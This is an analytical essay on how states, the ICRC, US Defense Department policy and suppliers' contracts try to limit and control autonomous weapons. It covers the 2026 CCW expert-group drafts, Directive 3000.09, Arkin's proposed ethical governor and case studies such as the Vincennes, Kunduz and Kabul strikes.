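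Clause B, which contains the use limits, requires that those responsible be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. It names limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself, but gives no figures. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, the ICRC's delegate cited the lack of figures as evidence that the measures were already a bare minimum.

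The number of engagements nearly disappeared as a separate limit when the Chair's suggestions of August 2026 omitted it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it back. A separate limit is useful because a commander could read a limit on the "scale" of an operation as covering only area and time, though it arguably covers the number of strikes too. Under that reading, a system with twenty munitions could use all of them in one small valley in ten minutes. A cap on engagements is also the easiest limit to check, because investigators can count craters afterwards.

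Under Clause C, states should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. If the drone finds no launcher in its woodland, it may not extend its search to the next valley or start accepting poorer matches to its target profile. This clause protects the other limits, because otherwise the weapon could change them itself. It does not help if the parameters were too loose from the start, for example if a drone has permission to attack any vehicle in a province.

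The drafters had trouble deciding how large a change must be before it counts. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the Chair said on 3 September that the revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" doesn't seem much clearer. A rule could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve any increase in the area, the time, the range of target types or the number of engagements.

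Clause D requires that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" matters a great deal. A munition with no radio link could comply by means of a timer, though no one could stop it once the pupils came out of school. (Other CCW rules put figures on such timers for mines, but this clause has none.)

Clause E told states to keep the weapons within "a defined perimeter" and restrict them to "military objects", to reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC's working paper cites this clause as an earlier version of its own restriction, but it lacks the words "by nature". Without them, the borrowed bus might count as a military object while it carries soldiers, so the December wording might not have solved the problem the ICRC describes. By July 2026, the list had shrunk to four measures and no longer included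 this restriction. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, describes the four as chain of command, operational limits, human approval of changes and deactivation.

None of the five December clauses requires anyone to watch the weapon while it works or requires an army to keep civilians away. Most are what the SIPRI and ICRC study calls controls on the weapon's parameters. A state that fitted a timer could satisfy the clauses without supervising the weapon.

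### Minimum or menu

States disagreed about whether they must apply every measure on the list. The ICRC told the group on 1 September that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It added that two of the clauses require only that a user *can* limit or deactivate the weapon, not that the user do so each time. Canada's delegate said that the measures should depend on the context and that Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "inter alia" and "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options.

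The ICRC has the better argument, because each measure covers a weakness in another. Limiting the search area does little if the weapon can redraw it, and an off switch won't prevent a strike that nobody saw coming. Applying all four measures would burden armed forces little. The Phalanx, for example, has a commander, a fixed target profile, a short range and an off switch, so it would meet all four requirements. It is reasonable to ask the owner of a weapon that lacks one of these to explain why.

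This view demands little direct control over the weapon. In the same debate, the ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require control over its effects in a specific attack. Singapore objected to wording under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the system was operating, arguing that no one could do that against a missile that arrives within seconds.

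Singapore is right about missile defence, but a drone that searches for an hour leaves time for a person to intervene. A rule could require the capacity to intervene wherever the time between activation and strike is long enough for a person to use it. The drafts left whether to require it to context.

In August the Chair also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could be read as a demand for continuous control of the system. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that an armed force needs. Timers and geographical boundaries, for example, are controls but are not human. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns, and Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. The new order makes it easier for a state to claim that a technical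 safeguard is all the control it needs, provided that someone exercised judgement at some point.

### What the adopted report left out

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down". Most of the table below is based on its list of what was lost, and the last row comes from the Chair's explanation of the revised draft.

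| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | Draft of July 2026 | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard for ethical considerations | Box III, 7A | Paragraph 36 | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Paragraph 39(c) | Cut |
| Compliance with international law beyond IHL | Box III, 6 | Paragraph 35 | Cut |
| Applying the rules to design and development | Box III, 8 | Paragraph 37 | Cut |
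| No manufacture or transfer of unlawful weapons | Box III, 4 | Paragraph 34 | Cut on 3 September |

The December draft did not include the four technical qualities in the second row, because the Chair had removed them from an earlier draft. They were back by July but disappeared again in the last two days of the session. Comparing only the December draft with the adopted report would therefore not reveal the dispute over them.

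Paragraph numbers can also mislead readers because they changed between drafts. The list of control measures was paragraph 7 of Box III in December, paragraph 36 in July, 38 in the Chair's August suggestions and 37 in the revised draft of 3 September. By the following evening it was apparently 36 again, since a Turkish statement in the United Nations transcript placed the clause on mission parameters at 36(D).

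Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts, but doesn't say which state sought which cut. The United Nations (2026) transcript of 2 September gives more evidence on the four qualities. Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability had no clear meaning, and offered to work on definitions. In the same debate, the United States said that several of the remaining paragraphs misstated IHL or went beyond the group's mandate.

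Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms. Under the text, people should decide from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it will be lawful. They can do this only if they can foresee how the weapon will behave (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). States should also hold individuals accountable and investigate incidents, so investigators must be able to reconstruct what the weapon did (traceability) and why (explainability).

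The argument is persuasive in the case of the farm lorry. Without the drone's camera images and a record of how closely the lorry matched the target profile, no one can tell whether the commander set careless limits, the engineers wrote a bad profile or the enemy put up a decoy. Russia's complaint has some merit when applied to "explainable", since image-recognition software rarely gives reasons that a soldier could follow and the drafts did not specify how much explanation would be enough. Traceability is much easier to define. A rule could require the weapon to store its sensor data and decisions, and to transmit them before impact if the impact will destroy it.

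The cuts therefore differ in importance. Losing "predictability" may matter least, because IHL already requires attackers to estimate the harm they expect, and they can't do that with a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee. Cutting "traceability" removed something that existing law doesn't supply, since no IHL rule on attacks requires a weapon to keep records. The reference to ethics was brief and vague, and the CCW's preamble still invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". But the reference gave opponents of anti-personnel weapons wording they could cite in the part of the text about control.

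### Whether the text only restates existing law

A post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, objects that the final report does little more than restate existing international humanitarian law. This objection is fairly strong, because the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians and holds commanders responsible for their subordinates. The clauses that most arguably go further contain no figures, and the report is not legally binding.

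The ICRC concedes part of the point. It proposed banning the targeting of people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, partly so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. The July draft contained neither rule. The ICRC also says the requirement to control a weapon's effects comes from existing law.

Defenders have two replies, the first of which concerns accountability. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, the Chair said that some states want new rules because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, which may leave gaps when a machine selects the target. The United States and Russia think existing law is enough. This reply supports some kind of treaty, but it doesn't justify the adopted text, which repeats that people remain responsible without specifying who answers for which failure.

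The more convincing reply is that general duties need translating into measures that someone can check. IHL requires commanders to take all feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify search areas or time limits, or forbid software to change its own mission. Two careful commanders could therefore follow the same rule and set very different limits. The CCW's mine protocol is a precedent for this kind of translation, because it supplemented the general prohibition of indiscriminate attacks with duties to fence, mark and record minefields. An inspector can check whether a minefield is fenced much more easily than whether a commander respected the principle of distinction.

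By that standard, the September text is about half finished. It names the right things to limit but doesn't say how tightly. Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, and Human Rights Watch, despite its complaints, considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Both judgements are compatible with the Lieber Institute post's legal analysis. A list of things to limit that the United States, Russia and the ICRC can all accept is useful if negotiators then specify the limits.

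### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly during the drafting. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states in August, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the end of the September session, there were 76, including 70 parties, according to Human Rights Watch.

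Seventy is a small majority of the convention's 128 parties. People sometimes cite the full 128 instead. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. This means that no state blocked the report, not that all 128 governments want a treaty or even like the text. The counts also matter less than they would in a body that votes, since the CCW works by consensus.

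Supporters put their hopes in the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, which the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had called the clearest path to a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. On 18 November, three days before the conference reached its decision, the ICRC issued another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

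On 21 November, governments agreed to start drawing up international rules and gave experts two years to do it. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch had called in September for a mandate to negotiate a new law, and the agreement falls short of that.

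The experts can now return to what the September text left out or left vague, including the missing duty to keep records and the limits without figures. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the decision, a post on the ICRC blog called on states to revisit the ban on weapons that target people.

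## The view that commanders should choose the form of control

The United States, Russia and Türkiye think that existing law already contains the rules needed for autonomous weapons. IHL sets out what an attacker must achieve, such as sparing civilians and soldiers who have surrendered. On this view, the commander chooses how to achieve it, for example by having a person approve each shot from one weapon and by limiting another to a small search area.

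The best argument for letting commanders choose the form of control is that weapons differ so much. If a Phalanx gun had to wait for approval of each burst, the ship it defends could be lost. A drone crew hunting for a rocket launcher behind a village may have an hour and a video link to check for children. A rule strict enough for the drone crew would be too slow to use on the ship. Nobody watches a munition that searches for warships far from any shipping lane, but there is little there for it to hit by mistake.

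Commanders also want to win, so a rule that lets them choose the safeguard gives the choice to the people whom the safeguard is supposed to restrain. How well such a rule protects life depends heavily on which duties come with that choice.

### Judgment rather than control

The United States has published its version of those duties in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued the original in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The directive binds American forces and officials as internal policy, not as a statute or treaty. It mainly requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

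The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a US government paper from August 2018 that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term". According to that paper, no single level of human judgement suits every context. The Pentagon chose the word because it is flexible, and Article 36 avoided it for the same reason.

The word "judgment" is just as deliberate. The directive requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. A captain who fires a homing missile at a warship over the horizon can't steer it, but has still judged whether to sink that ship. The choice of word matters in practice because a judgment can be complete before the weapon takes off, whereas control in the ordinary sense continues throughout the flight.

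The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to stay in the loop, although people sometimes describe it that way. Michael Horowitz, who had written the 2015 list of requirements with Paul Scharre, was by 2023 the Pentagon official in charge of the policy. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

### What the directive requires of a weapon

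A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, a drone that has found no launcher when its forty minutes are up may not keep searching without that input.

The directive holds the weapon to the commander's intentions but hardly restrains the commander. It contains no figures, so an officer who intends to search a province for a week may use a weapon that does so. It also sets no separate limit on the number of engagements, although the other "operational constraints" it mentions could include one.

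The rules on interfaces are more concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take, and it must give them feedback on the system's status. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The Geneva text lost similar wording in September, so American policy is stricter than the UN text on this point, at least on paper.

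The interface must provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. This requirement doesn't oblige developers to build a weapon that someone can stop in flight, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that no one can override. But the directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. An AI-guided munition beyond radio range would presumably have to disengage or deactivate itself. The directive doesn't explain how to reconcile the two provisions.

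It does define an acceptable failure rate, but only loosely. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That is sensible, but it leaves officials to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects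 that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode, such as a missile aimed at a chosen tank | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a crewed base or vessel against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, such as the Phalanx | No |
| Supervised weapon that strikes objects to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | No |
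| Autonomous weapon that applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects | No |
| Other autonomous weapons that no earlier approval covers, such as a drone that finds and attacks launchers by itself | Yes, twice |
| Approved weapon with substantially different software, targets, missions or surroundings | Yes, twice again |

The three exemptions from senior review for autonomous weapons cover only weapons that target "materiel", the military term for equipment. An autonomous gun that targets people approaching a base therefore needs senior approval, even with an operator watching it. But a crewed patrol boat is arguably materiel too, so a supervised weapon that guards a robot vessel might fire on a crewed boat without having gone through the review.

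The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important, and it depends on intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. This includes missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker detects only what the operator chose. If the seeker switches on over the woods with both the launcher and the farm lorry in view, the missile may home in on the lorry, yet it still counts as semi-autonomous. The definition does set a clear limit, because an operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank. The Geneva chair made much the same distinction in a statement in September.

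The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes software that only recommends targets, unless that software belongs to a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for changing the definition so that the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon system. The directive would then cover the label on the approving officer's screen, which may matter more than anything in the missile.

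The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still meet the design standards, but no senior official will have checked that it does.

### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September. The 2023 text governs until a replacement takes effect, and a replacement could change any of the details above.

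The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the deployment of AI, and it requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. But it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the update applied that definition to weapons in flight, American policy would come closer to requiring control than it did in 2023.

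In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a modest revision that tightens the definitions.

A yearly review suits the technology, which changes faster than a ten-year policy can. But it makes the standard easier to loosen quietly and harder for allies or soldiers to learn.

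### Russia, Türkiye and other states

Russia would leave governments even more room. At a September meeting to prepare the Review Conference, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. He said states should decide on the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript, and he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. His statement contained no requirement that a weapon could fail to meet, while the American directive gives engineers and officers at least some requirements to comply with.

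Türkiye made a narrower point on 4 September, shortly before the Geneva group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. She added that states should not read them as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. This seems right as a reading of the law, and the ICRC reads IHL similarly.

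Another of Türkiye's reservations is more worrying. Its delegate said the clause on mission parameters still allows autonomous functions that a human has authorized beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is harmless enough, but self-protection could cover a drone that destroys a radar because the radar has locked on to it, under an authorization somebody gave weeks earlier.

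Israel's position is close to the American one because it relies on a human to choose the target rather than on continuous control of the system. India's objection to the words "is capable of" was about which systems the text would cover, not how commanders should control them.

China fits this group less well than Russia does. It too wanted a narrower characterization, but at the September meeting it supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the convention. It also insisted on reaching the next mandate by consensus, which would preserve its veto.

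The main objection to leaving the matter to states, made by Austria's delegate, is that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law that states all claim to apply. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, already counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. In a joint operation, an officer from one country may set the search area for another country's drone, and each country may assume that the other's rules provide a check its own rules lack.

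### Limits in suppliers' contracts

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can write their own limits into the contract. A clause that bans use in fully autonomous weapons removes one of the commander's options, and in 2026 the American government set out to eliminate such clauses.

On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to adopt a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, and the dispute became a legal one.

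The government's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The reasoning is that suppliers have no place in the chain of command, which runs from elected leaders down to the soldiers who carry out the mission.

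That is a strong argument against a remote off switch. A company that disabled targeting software during a battle could get soldiers killed, and its staff would know little about what was happening on the ground. The argument is weaker against a contract clause that both sides agree to before delivery, because the army then knows the limit and can buy a different product for the excluded task. The supplier may also have a good technical reason for the clause. It has probably seen its model fail in more ways than the buyer has, and it can doubt that the model is fit to choose targets on its own without claiming that such weapons are unlawful.

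"Any lawful use" could also allow uses that violate military policy. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so fielding a weapon without its required senior review could violate the directive without breaking the law of war. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have little ground to object.

Even so, contract terms are a poor way to protect the people in the village. The supplier may not be able to see what soldiers do with a classified system, and a competitor may offer the same product without the clause. The term "fully autonomous" also needs a definition, and Just Security says people routinely conflate the existing categories. A clause that holds covers only one company's product and ends with the contract.

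### What would breach the standard

Suppose the drone has destroyed the farm lorry and killed its driver. An auditor with access to the files and the software could easily establish some breaches of the directive. Officials broke it if the drone needed senior approval and they fielded it without that approval or a waiver. The armed service broke it if it never certified that the operators had the required training. The designers fell short if they let the drone keep searching past its time limit.

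The central standard is much harder to breach because it is mainly a rule about design. The weapon must *allow* people to exercise appropriate judgement, and it may have done so even if the officer approved the strike after a two-second glance. A separate provision requires those who authorize or operate weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, but the care it requires also depends on what counts as "appropriate". The driver's death does not prove a breach either, because the directive treats it as an unintended engagement and tolerates an acceptable level of those.

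Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the reissued directive for leaving unclear what an appropriate level is and who decides. It also noted that "shall" had become "will". The change probably matters little, since the directive uses "will" for commands throughout, but the complaint about "appropriate" is serious.

A vague standard can still work, however. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" to drivers and surgeons, and lawyers have a fair idea of what it requires because judges publish their reasons and later judges follow them. IHL's own rule on proportionality is no more exact than the directive. But the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no public body of decided cases. Fourteen years after the first version, an outsider can't point to a weapon that failed the test and learn why.

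The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific duties. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These duties would be hard to meet for a munition with no radio link, which is where a flexible standard is most useful to the armed forces. But they would give an investigator something to look for in the wreckage of the lorry. The same committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so legislators who favour autonomous weapons evidently did not think specific duties would make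 the weapons ineffective.

### Who outside the military could tell

Outsiders can see very little of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the senior review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop found that the department was still saying little. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew a weapon's target profile could build decoys to match it. It is harder to see how knowing the number of reviews would help an enemy.

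Congress can see more than the public can. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the GAO, the congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that the department's AI weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage. The finding shows that an auditor with access can find lapses the public would not otherwise hear about, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, which is separate from those guidelines.

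The department also has its own test office, whose job includes judging whether weapons have met the standards for realistic testing. The Senate draft would expand the office's duties, while the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a commentary Horowitz wrote with Nguyen after leaving the Pentagon, describes the June memorandum as placing accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. A commander's superiors are well placed to discipline carelessness but are unlikely to publicize it.

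Foreign governments have even less information. The usual answer is the legal review that states carry out before they adopt a new weapon. In the UN record of the Geneva debate on these reviews, Ukraine's delegate observed that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective procedures while some parties to it have none. Treaty membership is therefore weak evidence that a state reviewed its weapon. Britain saw the most value in states voluntarily sharing how they conduct reviews. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

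Outsiders could learn a good deal without seeing source code. A government could remain free to choose the form of control and still publish how many weapons it reviewed, rejected and exempted each year, and how many waivers it granted. It could also publish a summary of each wrongful strike, including the search area, the time limit and the last human decision before impact. The Senate draft includes a repository of failures and near misses, which could provide data for this reporting if Congress made part of it public.

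## The view that more autonomy can save lives

Rules that require human approval are based on the assumption that the person will usually make the attack safer. Some engineers, officers and governments doubt this. They think people in combat make so many mistakes that a good enough machine would kill fewer of the wrong people. If they are right, a rule against using such a machine would lead to more of these deaths.

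Suppose jamming cuts the video link to a drone hunting for a launcher behind a village. If a person must approve each strike, the drone can't attack. The launcher then keeps firing at a town, or the commander shells the area with artillery, which can't distinguish a launcher from a farm lorry at all. Requiring human approval therefore sometimes leads to the use of a cruder weapon instead of more careful human judgment.

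The argument also has a legal version, based on the duty to take feasible precautions. Larry Lewis (2018), who studied American operations for the research organisation CNA, argued that if autonomous weapons hit fewer wrong targets than other weapons, using them might count as such a precaution. An army that owned such a weapon but sent a more error-prone crew instead might then be breaking the law.

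### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even if waiting leads to its destruction. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine more information faster and to report abuses by the soldiers beside them.

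He supports this with a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Angry troops were twice as likely to behave unethically. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

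These figures are bad, but they mostly describe troops who deal with civilians face to face, so they are weaker evidence about operators who approve strikes from a screen. Some of the advantages on Arkin's list also come from having nobody on board, so remotely piloted drones share them. And aircraft often attack to protect troops on the ground. A robot ordered to protect those troops would be less able to wait before firing than one that risked only itself.

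Arkin also cites US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. He takes this as a sign of how hard it is to turn people into fighters. Historians have disputed the figures, but if they are right, they support Human Rights Watch's point about soldiers' resistance to killing, and they count against autonomy for anyone who wants fewer deaths overall.

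### The ethical governor

Arkin's practical proposal is the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It is software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. In the prototype, an attack goes ahead only if it passes four checks:

1. The system's certainty about what the target is must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
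2. The attack must break none of the coded prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One of them protects hospitals.
3. At least one coded obligation must call for the attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys in a given zone.
4. The software must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected civilian harm within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

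If the attack fails any check, the weapon does not fire. It is also designed to treat a target who has surrendered or been wounded as a noncombatant, and to alert friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

Arkin's team tried the prototype on a simulated aircraft. In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the cemetery as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It could do so because the convoy's rating allowed limited civilian harm. For targets with the highest rating, the settings allowed even high civilian harm.

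The team invented those settings for the demonstration, but somebody would have to choose them for a real governor. People would still decide how many taxi passengers a convoy is worth, and they would do so well before the attack, as they do with the use limits that the ICRC favours.

As far as is publicly known, the governor is also a long way from military use. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use it. In a paper for UNODA (2017), he described the whole field as basic research and thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away.

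### Three attacks that people got wrong

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A crew member picked up a military identification code and linked it to the airliner, and the crew labelled the contact an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the crew member's equipment was still reading signals from the airfield. Crew members then told the captain that the contact was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*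 (1988) found that the ship's computer had shown the airliner climbing throughout, to almost 13,000 feet. The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Arkin cites this case as an example of scenario fulfilment, and the investigators agreed that it may have played a part. They also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data.

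However, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision. The ship's Aegis combat system could not identify types of aircraft. Without the F-14 label, the crew would still have classed the airliner as "unidentified assumed hostile". A machine programmed to fire at unidentified aircraft that approach and ignore warnings might therefore have shot it down too. Some people also judged the aircraft correctly. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, decided it was no threat, and an officer on the Vincennes told that ship's captain that it might be a commercial flight.

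On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It killed 42 people, including 14 staff of Doctors Without Borders, the charity that ran the hospital. The crew meant to attack an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away. CENTCOM (2016), the American command for the region, blamed human errors, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment, and found that fatigue had contributed. None of those involved knew they were firing on a hospital, although the US military had its location, according to GBH's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015). The Pentagon says the gunship fired for 29 minutes, while the charity says the attack lasted more than an hour.

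A governor might have stopped this attack if it had held the hospital's coordinates and had data on where the guns were pointing. The American command later adopted a simpler version of the idea when it began loading its no-strike list into aircraft systems in advance. Neither measure needs a weapon that chooses its own targets. Because a governor only blocks attacks, an army can fit one to a weapon that also needs a person's approval, so that either the governor or the person can prevent a strike. Kunduz is therefore strong evidence for adding an automatic veto, but only weak evidence for letting weapons fire without a person's approval.

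On 29 August 2021, three days after 13 Americans died at Kabul's airport, a US drone strike in the city killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes how a team in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours and mistook an innocent man, Zemari Ahmadi, for a terrorist. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports the Air Force inspector general's view that the short timeline made such an error hard to catch.

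The inspector general found confirmation bias and communication breakdowns but no violation of law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He told the defence publisher Janes and other reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself, and that the mistake was probably in linking it to a particular house and car. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, add that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

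An autonomous weapon could easily have made the same mistake. Once officers had chosen that car as the target, a machine that recognised cars perfectly would have found it and killed the same people. Software that searched the video for children might have saved them, but only by blocking the strike, as in Kunduz.

### Where the mistakes began

In Lewis's study, about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan occurred because troops mistook civilians for fighters and attacked them. Most of the others were people near a real target. Troops also misidentify their own side, and friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties that Lewis counts in the 2003 fighting in Iraq.

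Lewis describes six incidents, though he does not count how often the mistake arose before the decision to fire. In four of them, the shooters relied on false information from someone or something else (in one, a Patriot battery had classified an American jet as a missile). In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts watching drone video reported children in a convoy, but their report never reached the ground troops who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. In Nasiriyah in 2003, at least ten marines died after troops on the ground told American pilots that no friendly forces were beyond a bridge.

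In the other two incidents, soldiers misread what they saw for themselves. In Kunar in 2011, troops who had come under attack every day for a week saw girls cutting grass with sickles on a ridge and mistook them for armed men. The soldiers killed one girl and wounded four.

Lewis chose these incidents as illustrations, so they don't show how often such incidents happen. They show why he thinks approval at the last moment is inadequate and comes too late. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did some of the work of protecting civilians before operations began. It studied what normal life looked like in an area, and it placed snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on artillery or bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Over time, the force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions.

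His evidence therefore supports more human control before the attack, not less control overall. It doesn't show that the last check is useless. In Uruzgan, the pilots stopped firing when they saw people whose brightly coloured clothes suggested they were women. A record of wrongful strikes also leaves out every strike that somebody refused to carry out, so it makes human approval look worse than it is.

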